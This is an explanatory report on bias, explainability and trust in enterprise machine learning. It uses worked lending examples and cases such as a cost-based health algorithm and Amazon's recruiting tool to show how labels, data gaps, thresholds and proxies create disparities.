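# Bias and Explainability as Obstacles to Trust in Enterprise Machine Learning

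## What bias, explainability and trust mean when a company relies on a model

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from past examples instead of a programmer writing it by hand. Companies use these models to rank job applicants, price loans, flag payments that look fraudulent and decide which patients or customers get extra help. AI in the broad sense, which includes chatbots and coding tools, is now common in business. When Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries for the McKinsey report *The state of AI in 2026*, nearly nine in ten reported regular use in at least one business function.

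Models that make decisions about people draw two common complaints. One is that a model may be biased, serving some groups worse than others. The other is that it lacks explainability, so the people who run it or live with its decisions often cannot find out why it made them. Bias and explainability each have several meanings, and a company that confuses them can fix the wrong problem.

### From past loans to a decision

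A bank that wants to predict whether applicants will repay starts with records of its old loans. Each record holds features, the facts known when the customer applied (income, existing debts, missed payments), and a label, the outcome the bank learned later (repaid or defaulted). A training algorithm starts with a provisional rule, then repeatedly compares the rule's predictions with the labels and adjusts the numbers inside the rule to reduce the errors. In the simplest models these numbers are weights, one for each feature, while in larger models they set the branching points of hundreds of small decision trees or the strengths of the connections in a neural network.

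The finished model takes a new applicant's features and returns a score, commonly an estimated probability of repayment. The company then sets a threshold and approves applicants who score above it. Suppose a lender earns 1 unit on a loan that the customer repays and loses 4 on a default. Lending to someone whose probability of repayment is p brings an expected profit of p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.8. A lender that cared only about profit and was confident that its scores were accurate probabilities would set the threshold at 0.8. Raising the threshold reduces defaults but turns away more people who would have repaid.

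Now take an invented lender, the "example lender", with two groups of applicants. Group A has 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 would repay. Group B also has 1,000, of whom 600 would repay. The share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true is its base rate, so the base rates here are 80% and 60%. Statisticians call a table that sets decisions against outcomes a confusion matrix, and the lender's model produces these two:

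| Group and decision | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 700 | 60 | 760 |
| A, refused | 100 | 140 | 240 |
| B, approved | 420 | 100 | 520 |
| B, refused | 180 | 300 | 480 |

Approving someone who would repay is a true positive, and approving someone who would default is a false positive. Refusing someone who would repay is a false negative, and refusing someone who would default is a true negative. (Some credit-risk texts count default as the positive outcome, which swaps the names.) The model is right about 1,560 of the 2,000 applicants, or 78%. That figure counts a bad loan and a wrongly refused customer as equal mistakes, and it doesn't show that the model is right about 840 people in A but only 720 in B. Analysts can build several fairness measures from these eight counts, some of which can conflict.

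A real lender rarely finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so in practice someone has to estimate the table's two "refused" rows.

MLOps, short for machine-learning operations, is the set of practices an organisation uses to build, release, monitor and update its models. The work has six stages: problem definition, data, training, evaluation, release and monitoring. Problem definition means choosing what to predict and what to do with the prediction. "Default" might mean three missed payments in the first year or a debt never recovered, and the two definitions yield different models. Next the team gathers past records, labels them and trains the model. It then evaluates the model on records kept out of training, since a model can do well on familiar cases by memorising them. Release connects the model to the live system that staff and applicants use.

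During monitoring, staff look for drift, which is a change after training in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them. TechTarget's *Strategies to reduce machine learning bias*, a trade-press guide, gives the example of a credit model trained on pre-pandemic finances that misjudges borrowers whose work and spending have since changed. If the drift is serious, the company retrains the model and goes through the stages again. But bias can emerge during retraining, as it can during data sourcing, labelling and model design, according to Gaurav Pathak of the data-management company Informatica, whom the guide quotes.

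### Three meanings of "bias"

In statistics, bias is systematic error, the difference between a method's average estimate and the true value. If a model predicts that 70% of a group of borrowers will repay and 80% do, it is biased in this sense, whoever the borrowers are.

In most discussions of AI, "bias" means a disparity, a measured difference between groups in decisions or errors. The example lender approves 760 people in group A and 520 in group B. That is a disparity whatever its cause, and it may or may not be unfair.

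To a lawyer, bias suggests illegal discrimination. A measured difference between groups can't establish that alone, because the answer also depends on the reason for the difference and on what the company could have done instead. Stanford HAI's annual review, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), describes fairness as the prevention of "unjustified discrimination and systematic disadvantage". Much of the argument in real cases is about whether the discrimination was unjustified.

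A model can easily be biased in one of these three senses and not in another. A score can be free of statistical bias in both groups and still leave a gap in approvals, because fewer people in B would repay. A lender could close the gap by refusing good applicants from A at random, but that would make its decisions less accurate and expose it to a different complaint of discrimination.

Anti-discrimination law covers protected groups, people who share a characteristic such as sex, race or age. American lawyers use the term disparate treatment for treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, and disparate impact for a neutral rule that disadvantages one group more without adequate justification. British and European law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. For example, a lender commits disparate treatment if it asks women for a larger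 deposit than men. If it instead requires every applicant to have spent five years at the same address, it may turn away a far larger share of applicants born abroad. Whether that is unlawful depends on the justification, namely whether the rule predicts repayment and whether a milder one would work equally well.

Deleting the protected characteristic from the data removes only the most obvious form of disparate treatment. A model can still recover much of the deleted information from a few proxies, which are other features, such as a postcode, that can stand in for it.

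The remedy for a disparity depends on its source. Data bias arises when the way training data were collected, recorded or labelled makes them misrepresent the people or the outcome in question. Model bias arises when the choice of objective, features, algorithm, threshold or use creates a disparity or enlarges one already in the data.

TechTarget lists seven kinds of machine-learning bias, and most fit this division. Sampling bias (face recognition trained mainly on images of white men) and measurement bias (wearable health devices calibrated for one population) are faults in the data. What it calls algorithmic bias, as in a credit model optimised solely for profit, is model bias. Exclusion bias can be either, since leaving people out of the records is a fault in the data, while leaving out a useful feature is a choice about the model. Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output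 unchecked, arises only once people use the model.

Lists like this one can obscure the possibility that the records are complete and accurate and describe an unequal world. Perhaps people in B repay less often because their jobs are less secure. A model that made no mistakes would then approve 800 people in A and 600 in B, a gap of 200. Cleaning the data would not remove that gap. The lender would have to decide whether to defend it or change the loans on offer.

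### Readable models and added explanations

An interpretable model is one whose full calculation a person can read. The usual example is a loan scorecard that gives points for a clean payment record, gives fewer for a high card balance, and approves applicants who score above a fixed total. A loan officer can redo the sum by hand, and a refused customer can see where they lost points. The scorecard may still be unfair, even though people can see how it works.

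Nobody can follow several hundred decision trees in that way, so companies run a second calculation to explain the model's predictions afterwards. A common method is feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to one prediction. It might attribute most of a low score to card debt and a little to a short time in the job. Feature attribution works differently from the model and makes its own assumptions, so it can describe the model wrongly. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computed, whether or not it persuades anyone.

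The difference affects the people the model makes decisions about. If the example lender's model relied on postcode while the explanation cited income, a refused applicant would receive a plausible reason and might spend a year trying to raise their income when it wasn't why they were refused. Common definitions of explainability do little to prevent this. Stanford HAI defines it as the ability to provide an "understandable, context-appropriate rationale" for a system's outputs, including the key factors behind a decision. This definition at most implies that the stated factors must be the real ones.

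### Trust, and whose trust

Trust is a person's belief that a system will perform. Trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that belief, and reliance is whether the person acts on its output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on decisions made with AI advice, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and notes that either can occur without the other. People may trust a system because it agrees with them, without assessing its advice, or they may have to rely on one they doubt.

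People also answer surveys differently when asked whether AI is trustworthy and whether they would rely on it. According to TechTarget's summary of KPMG's 2025 report, 56% of consumers considered AI systems trustworthy in 2024, while 43% were willing to rely on them. Both figures had fallen since 2022, from 63% and 52%. Even the second figure measures only what people say they would do, not whether they actually rely on AI.

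The useful target for a company is appropriate reliance, which Raees and Papangelis describe as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. A loan officer who always follows the example lender's model is right in 78% of cases, but approves 160 people who will default and refuses 280 who would have repaid. Counting how often the officer agrees with the model would not reveal these errors. Experiments can test whether an explanation helps anyone pick out those 440 cases, but few measure this well. Raees and Papangelis found only 22 studies that met their review criteria, which included an objective measure of appropriate reliance.

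People in different roles need different facts to decide whether to trust a model. Managers decide whether to use it, so they need to know its error rates, the consequences of each kind of error, how the errors are distributed across groups, and which controls would catch a failure. Many seem not to know the last of these. EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* reports that when the firm asked senior executives to match controls to five AI risks, 12% got all five right. Among chief risk officers, 11% did. These results call for some caution because EY sells help with AI governance and could benefit from showing that executives need it.

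Staff who use the model's output need information about the case in front of them, especially about when to doubt the score. People judged by the model need the actual reason for the decision, something they can do about it, and a way to challenge a mistake. In Stanford HAI's example of a fraud detector, investigators see the features that contributed most to each alert, while merchants get a plain-language account of why the system flagged a transaction and what steps they can take. Regulators need records that let them reconstruct and check a decision without relying on the company's account.

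Consumers are roughly twice as worried as senior executives about whether companies follow the principles of responsible AI, according to EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025).

### How often companies report these problems

Surveys of business leaders rank bias and explainability well below the top AI risks. Stanford HAI worked with McKinsey to survey about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). The respondents had responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment. Of these, 36% considered explainability a relevant risk and 30% considered equity and fairness relevant, each down four percentage points from the year before, compared with 74% for inaccuracy and 72% for cybersecurity. Only 23% said they were actively mitigating the explainability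 risk, and 22% the fairness risk.

That survey gives little sign of whether either problem holds back adoption. One question was about obstacles to introducing responsible-AI measures, and the leading answers were gaps in knowledge and training (59%), budgets (48%) and uncertain regulation (41%). Another was about what kept organisations from fully scaling AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Of the respondents, 62% named security and risk concerns, a broad category that could cover many problems. Neither bias nor explainability appears by name among the charted answers to either question. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary of a global survey, offers more direct evidence from finance. It lists biased data among the difficulties that hinder adoption, along with old computer systems and a shortage of skilled people. It also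 places bias and lack of explainability among the top-ranked risks, while noting that regulators, firms and vendors see the key risks differently.

Survey figures for the harm organisations have already suffered from AI vary so widely that the wording of the questions must explain much of the difference. In the Stanford and McKinsey survey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident, which the report defines by harms such as injury, disrupted infrastructure or breaches of rights. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) surveyed 1,993 people at all levels in 105 countries and asked about negative consequences, a much looser phrase. Of the respondents at organisations using AI, 51% reported at least one. EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives with some responsibility for AI at companies with revenue above $1 billion, and 99% reported financial losses from AI-related risks.

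The EY and McKinsey results also differ on whether bias or explainability causes more trouble. EY found that 53% had suffered from bias in outputs and called explainability "less prominent". In McKinsey's results, explainability was second only to inaccuracy among the consequences experienced, yet it was not among the risks that companies most often worked to mitigate. Both firms sell advice on managing these risks, so both gain when the problem looks large, but that does not explain why their rankings are opposite. The samples differ, and the systems respondents had in mind may differ too, since someone asked about "AI" in 2025 could think of a chatbot as readily as a credit model.

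All these figures depend on companies noticing the harm. A lender that never compares its refusals across groups can honestly report no trouble with bias. An older survey suggests how limited companies' knowledge of their own systems can be. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, neither of which sells a remedy for these problems, found that 75% of firms were already using AI. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reported that nearly half of those users had only a "partial understanding" of what they were using.

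## Choosing what to predict and checking the training data

A company can train a model only on outcomes it has recorded, so it often has to use these as proxies for the outcomes it cares about. For example, a hospital that wants to predict who will need care may have the model predict bills instead, and an employer looking for people who would do a job well may have it predict hiring decisions or managers' ratings.

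If the proxy differs from the real outcome only by random noise, the errors tend to cancel out over many examples. Systematic error does more damage, especially when it is larger for one group than another. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) call this label bias in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. The model learns the error, and testing it against the same records won't reveal the problem.

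### A health algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Outsiders can rarely examine them, but for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had the inputs, scores and objective of one widely used algorithm. They also had the later health records of the patients it scored. Their sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

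The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, though the two groups should have been about equally ill if the score measured need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse laboratory results and blood pressure readings at any given score. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black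 patients among those automatically identified for enrolment from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted costs accurately for both Black and White patients. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147, compared with $4,995 for White patients, and the figures were similarly close among patients with the highest scores. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill Black patients were. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers considered other explanations for the lower costs, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

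The researchers then trained three new models, again without race, changing only the label. The table describes the top 3% of patients from each model.

| Label the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
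| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, and nearly doubled the share of flagged patients who were Black. Doctors' review had raised that share much less. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

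The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found the same problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it kept the data, features and training process but switched to a label combining health with cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. That result comes from past records, and the paper doesn't report what happened to patients under a changed model.

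New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group about the algorithm in 2019, according to news coverage collected in the AI Incident Database. A federal rule followed in May 2025. It requires care providers to take steps to find and fix discriminatory decision tools, according to ACSH's *Are Race-Based Medical Algorithms Scapegoats?* *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) revisited the choice of label, comparing the same three candidates by how readily an algorithm learns each group's records. A sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased label.

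A company that can't change its label may still be able to choose better features. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use policing to explain why. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person is more likely to be arrested again but has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. Adding neighbourhood to a model can therefore improve its predictions of arrest while worsening its predictions of crime. They found a similar effect in the health data. A model that predicted cost from 128 features describing current health identified more high-need patients than one with 150 features that included past spending and demographics. It also selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme.

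Labels based on health can also be flawed. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, accept the argument against predicting cost but point to a similar problem in lung-cancer screening, where some models predict the years of life a scan would save. Black Americans have a shorter average life expectancy, partly because of income and where they live, so such a model may reflect those disadvantages instead of the benefit of the scan. Counts of chronic conditions are also imperfect, because people who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses.

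### Past discrimination and poor coverage

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) argues that the common explanation of "biased data" covers too many different problems to point to a solution. In its hypothetical example, an engineer's smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's because it was trained on too few women. The engineer collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague tries the same fix on a model that rates few women as suitable for a job, but nothing changes, because the model learned from human ratings that marked women down and the new records contain the same kind of ratings.

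Their framework lists six sources of harm. Historical, representation and measurement bias arise when data are generated, while aggregation, evaluation and deployment bias arise when the model is built and used. According to *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022), a later version added learning bias, in which modelling choices widen gaps in performance.

Accurate records can still contain historical bias. If employers have long underpaid one group, that underpayment will affect the decisions of a lender that relies on accurate income figures, and collecting more of them won't prevent this. Suresh and Guttag give the example of image searches for "CEO" in 2018, when women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies and Google chose to show a higher proportion of women in its results.

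Representation bias occurs when the training data covers a group poorly. A training algorithm reduces total error, so a group with few records has little influence on the model, which fits the majority's patterns. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Models trained on it were worse at recognising, for example, a bridegroom in pictures from India or Pakistan. Even a proportional sample can include too few examples of a group that makes up 5% of the population.

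Results for a whole country can hide the problem. SCORE2, a European heart-risk calculator, adjusts its predictions to the average risk in each of four regions. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (2025) cites Dutch analyses in which SCORE2 performed worse for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin. Test data can have the same gap as training data. Darker-skinned women appeared in only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face-analysis benchmarks, so a product could fail on this group and still score well.

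### Unequal measurement

Measurement bias can arise when a company monitors one group more closely than another. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 employees, and 100 people in each commit misconduct. The company detects 20% of the cases in group A and 40% in group B because it supervises B more closely. Its records therefore show 20 cases in A (2% of staff) and 40 in B (4%), and a model trained on them learns to rate B as twice as risky. The model will look accurate in testing because the records held back for the test contain the same error.

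More data of this kind won't help. With 10,000 people in each group, the files would hold 200 cases for A and 400 for B, so B would still look twice as risky. Using the model could make the problem worse. If the company watches B more closely because of the scores and detects 60% of cases there, the next year's files will show a rate of 6% for B and 2% for A, even though nobody's behaviour has changed. A model retrained on those files would then treat B as three times as risky.

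Dividing each recorded rate by its detection rate would give the true rate (2% ÷ 0.2 and 4% ÷ 0.4 both equal 10%), but the company doesn't know the detection rates. To estimate them, it could investigate a random sample from each group with equal effort. A thorough check of 500 people per group should find about 50 cases in each, or 10%, with a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points.

### Human judgements as labels

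Some labels record an opinion, such as a manager's rating or a decision to hire. A model trained on these labels predicts what the assessor would have thought, including any prejudice. If the assessors held men and women to different standards, the model can learn both standards.

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the usual example. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drew on accounts from five people familiar with the project. A team began building the software in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past applicants' CVs. Those CVs covered ten years and came mostly from men.

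By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It penalised CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to treat these terms neutrally, but this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The tool also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

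Dastin does not say what counted as success in the models' training. If it meant being hired by Amazon, any preference for men in past hiring decisions became part of the label. If the models instead favoured CVs that resembled earlier ones, the shortage of women's CVs could have had a similar effect. Amazon told Dastin that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

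### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender only learns whether a customer repays if it makes the loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. It also affects employers, who never see the work of people they turned away, and courts, which can't observe what a detained defendant would have done on bail.

The example lender's files would cover only the 1,280 applicants it approved. Among them, 92% of group A and 81% of group B repaid, compared with true rates of 80% and 60% among all applicants. Both groups therefore look safer than they are, and the gap between them looks about half its real size. The lender also can't see that it refused 100 of the 800 applicants in A who would have repaid, and 180 of the 600 in B. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the general point that a disparity calculated on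 accepted people misses any disparity among the rejected. According to research cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), tests of credit models on approved applicants have misstated both accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole.

A lender's data can lack repayment outcomes for most applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembled 390,644 loan applications made in 2012 to the American online lender LendingClub. The company had rejected 337,277 of them (86%), so nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid.

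Lenders try to fill the gap with reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have behaved from the records of accepted ones. A simple version assumes that people with the same recorded features would repay at the same rate whether or not the lender accepted them. This assumption fails if loan officers refused people for reasons missing from the file. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) notes that Crook and Banasik tested the assumptions behind reject inference in 2004 and found that they held only under narrow conditions.

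Newer work is no more encouraging. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examined 9,780 applications to a German bank. The bank had accepted 4,000 of them, and 169 of those defaulted. The paper concluded that the data could not identify what the correction was meant to correct for. It also cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that, over repeated retraining, reject inference can raise accuracy while recall (the true positive rate) collapses.

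The direct remedy is to lend to a random sample of the people the model would refuse. If the example lender did this for a tenth of its refusals, or 72 people, 28 would repay and 44 would default. The lender gains 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, so it would lose 148 units on the trial, compared with a profit of 480 on the loans it already makes. A smaller trial would be cheaper but would provide less evidence about each group.

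### Checking the data before training

*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports interviews with 26 practitioners, who traced fairness problems to data with gaps in coverage, imbalance and faulty labelling. Their remedies were inconsistent, and performance and deadlines often took priority over fairness. Four checks catch many of these data faults before training.

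The first check is to trace the source of each field. For every feature, and above all for the label, the team should find out who recorded it, when, for what purpose, and whether the process was the same for every group. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024), a set of consensus recommendations, says dataset documentation should flag labels that depend on someone's discretion, use a proxy, or have a known history of bias. Tracing also uncovers inconsistent record-keeping. In LendingClub's files, the loan amount for a rejected applicant is the sum requested, while for an accepted one it may be a lower sum set by the credit department. In the German bank's data, one variable had different categories in the accepted and rejected files. A model trained on files like these could treat such inconsistencies as real differences between applicants.

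Next, the team should tabulate the number of records in each group, the number with each outcome, and the share of blanks in every field. Even a large file can contain few cases of a given outcome. The German bank's 169 defaults, divided evenly among ten groups, would leave about 17 in each. The team should compare each group's coverage with its share of the people the model will be used on, who may differ from existing customers. The share of blanks matters because filling them can distort a group's data. If income is missing for 3% of group A and 20% of group B, and the team enters the overall median, a fifth of B is assigned an income that may mostly reflect A's earnings.

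The third check is to have a second person label a sample without seeing the first label. The percentage of matching labels can overstate how reliable they are, because some matches happen by chance. Suppose two recruiters assess 200 CVs, agree on 170 of them (85%), and each call 80% of the candidates suitable. By chance alone they would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. Here it is (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.53, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The team should calculate kappa for each group, since a much lower figure for women's CVs would mean that the labels on those CVs are less reliable.

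High agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, because two recruiters with the same prejudice will agree. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023) calls label bias "fundamentally unobservable" from ordinary records alone, and suggests examining part of the data more closely or comparing the label with another proxy. In diabetes prediction, for example, Coots and colleagues prefer a label that includes blood-test results to one based only on past diagnoses, which would miss more cases among people with less access to care.

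Automatic cleaning is a poor substitute for this work. Some tools discard labels that a classifier's confidence suggests are wrong. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) applied a standard filter of this kind to consumer credit data, and the filter removed default records at significantly different rates across income brackets. A team that cleans its data this way should count the deletions by group.

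In the last check, the team trains a second model to predict group membership from the other features and measures how often it ranks a random member of B above a random member of A. A result of 50% is no better than chance, while a result near 100% means that the other features still reveal almost everyone's group after the group field is deleted. Removing features one at a time shows which ones reveal it. A high figure doesn't prove unfairness, since a feature such as income may differ between groups and also bear on repayment. For each strong proxy, the team has to ask whether it is evidence about the real outcome or only about the recorded one.

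### What extra and synthetic data can repair

Collecting more data can fix poor coverage if the new data describe additional people from the underrepresented group. It can't fix a faulty label if the new data come from the same process as the original data, as Suresh and Guttag's two engineers found. Similarly, a lender learns little about the people it refuses by collecting data on more approved customers.

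Synthetic data are records that a program generates to resemble real ones. They can give a small group more influence during training, much as reweighting does by counting the group's real records more heavily. But 3,000 records generated from 30 rural applicants still contain only the information in those 30 applicants' records. Including the synthetic records in the test set would make the results look far more certain than they are.

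A faithful synthetic copy of a dataset also preserves its label bias. Obermeyer and colleagues publicly released a synthetic version of their dataset to protect patients' privacy, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found that cost predictions in this version favoured White patients. In the misconduct example, however many new employees a faithful generator produced, their recorded rates would still be 2% and 4%. A team could instruct it to produce equal rates, but these would be the team's assumption rather than something learned from the data.

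Simulations are more useful for showing how much a bad label can hide, because their designers know the true outcomes. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a bank whose repayment records were skewed in men's favour because men received easier conditions. The model learned only from these skewed records, and its accuracy against the true outcomes fell steadily as the skew grew. The corrections for unfairness relied on the same records, and only two reduced the problem: leaving gender out of the model, and adjusting its decisions afterwards to equalise approval rates for men and women.

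## How model design and training add bias

Choices made in design and training can introduce model bias. As a result, a model may work worse for one group even when the team has traced every data field, filled the gaps in coverage and checked the labels.

### Average error and shared rules

Even when the data covers a small group well, that group has little influence on a model trained to minimise average error. Suppose a model will make decisions about 900 people in group A and 100 in group B. One percentage point of accuracy is nine correct decisions in A and one in B. A change that gains one point in A and loses eight in B adds one correct decision overall, so training favours it.

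This conflict arises only if the groups differ in a way that matters to the prediction. When the same rule suits everyone, whatever improves the predictions for A also improves them for B. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* uses the term aggregation bias for the harm a single model does when the relationship between features and outcome varies between groups.

A lender's model might use only one feature, whether the applicant started a new job in the past year. In group A, a new job usually follows a dismissal, but many people in group B do seasonal work, and for them a new job means their income has continued.

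| Group | No new job: would repay | New job: would repay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 405 of 450 (90%) | 180 of 450 (40%) |
| B | 20 of 50 (40%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Everyone | 425 of 500 (85%) | 225 of 500 (45%) |

In both groups, 65% of people repay, and every record is correct. If the lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying exceeds 80%, it approves the people without a new job and refuses the rest. Half of each group is approved, so a comparison of approval rates would show no disparity. But the decisions are right for 75% of group A and only 25% of group B, while approving only people with a new job would be right for 75% of group B. Adding more people from group B to the data wouldn't solve this. With equal numbers from each group, the average repayment rate would be 65% both for people with a new job and for those without one, so the lender would approve nobody.

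Real groups rarely differ this sharply, but smaller differences can have a similar effect. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) compared the difference in error between groups when each group has its own model with the difference when a single model is trained on everyone. The shared model amplifies bias if it produces the larger difference. They showed that this can happen even when the groups are the same size, and that making the model larger doesn't always close the gap. Their mathematics covers linear models and a simplified kind of neural network, and they caution that more complex networks may behave differently.

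The type of model also affects bias. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) compared five common types trained on American mortgage data from 2021. On the equal opportunity measure, the gap between White and Black applicants ranged from 5% for a nearest-neighbour model, which copies the outcomes of similar past cases, to 24% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. On a measure based on precision (the share of those marked positive who really are positive), the random forest had the smallest gap, at 3%, while the others ranged from 14% to 19%. The study assumed that every refused applicant would have defaulted, so its figures are a better guide to how much the choice of model matters than to which type is fairest.

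### Weak features and missing values

A feature can also be less informative for one group than for another. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 loan applicants each, and 70% of each group would repay. Detailed credit files divide group A into 500 people with a 95% chance of repaying and 500 with a 45% chance. People in group B have borrowed too little for their files to distinguish them, so the model gives them all a 70% chance. These probabilities are all accurate. Yet if the lender requires at least an 80% chance, it approves 500 people in A and nobody in B, although 700 people in B would repay. To identify them, the lender needs a feature that is informative for B, such as a record of rent payments.

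The way a team handles missing values can also add bias. Filling them with the overall median can distort a small group's data, but the alternatives have problems too. Suppose income is missing for 27 of 900 applicants in group A and 20 of 100 in group B. If the team drops incomplete records, B's share of the data falls from 10% to 8.4%. If it adds a flag for "income missing", 43% of the flagged applicants will belong to B, so the flag becomes a partial proxy for group membership.

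### Thresholds, tuning and compression

A team can change the disparity in approval rates between two groups by moving the decision threshold, without changing the model. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. In A, 600 score 0.9, 200 score 0.7 and 200 score 0.6, while in B, 200 score 0.9, 300 score 0.7 and 500 score 0.4. A threshold of 0.8 approves 60% of A and 20% of B, a gap of 40 points. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 narrows the gap to 30 points, but lowering it to 0.55 widens the gap to 50.

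Budgets often determine the threshold, as when an agency can help only the 10% of people with the highest scores. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, included such limits in a test of nine design decisions. They trained a model for each of 61,440 combinations to predict which low-income Americans had public health insurance. They measured disparity as the largest gap in true or false positive rates between any two racial groups. It ranged from 0 to 1, the full scale, and was only weakly related to performance. The method of splitting the records into training and test sets explained 38% of the variation in disparity, the threshold 8%, and the interaction between the two another 31%.

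That range exaggerates how much design matters. The measure was the largest gap between any two of nine groups, and the smallest group made up about 0.01% of the data, so a handful of people could produce a disparity of 1. A model that gives everyone the same answer has a disparity of 0, the best possible value, even though it is useless.

Tuning adjusts settings such as how long training lasts and how strongly it penalises large weights. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) cites evidence that models learn difficult and underrepresented features late in training, so stopping early can hurt the people those features describe. But Subramonian and colleagues found that stopping early can reduce bias amplification in some cases. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) found that amplification varied greatly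 during training and occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the outcome. No single stopping rule is safe for every model, so a team has to check the errors in each group.

Compression, which removes or rounds a model's weights so that it needs less computing power to run, calls for the same check. With 900 people in A and 100 in B, a compressed model that lost five points of accuracy in B and none in A would lose only half a point overall, which many teams would accept without looking further. The measure teams use to compare candidate models can also affect who is harmed by errors. Forde (2021) found this with medical images in *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications*.

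### Why deleting the protected characteristic fails

A model can still discriminate by race or sex after a company removes that field from the data, because other fields may be correlated with it. Many companies assume that removing the field is enough, an approach researchers call fairness through unawareness. Suppose a lender scores 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, and people in B repay less often. One district is home to 90 of the people in A and 80 of the people in B. A model that has the group field may lower the score of everyone in B. Without that field, it can lower the score of everyone in the district instead, so 80 people in B still lose points and 90 people in A now lose them too.

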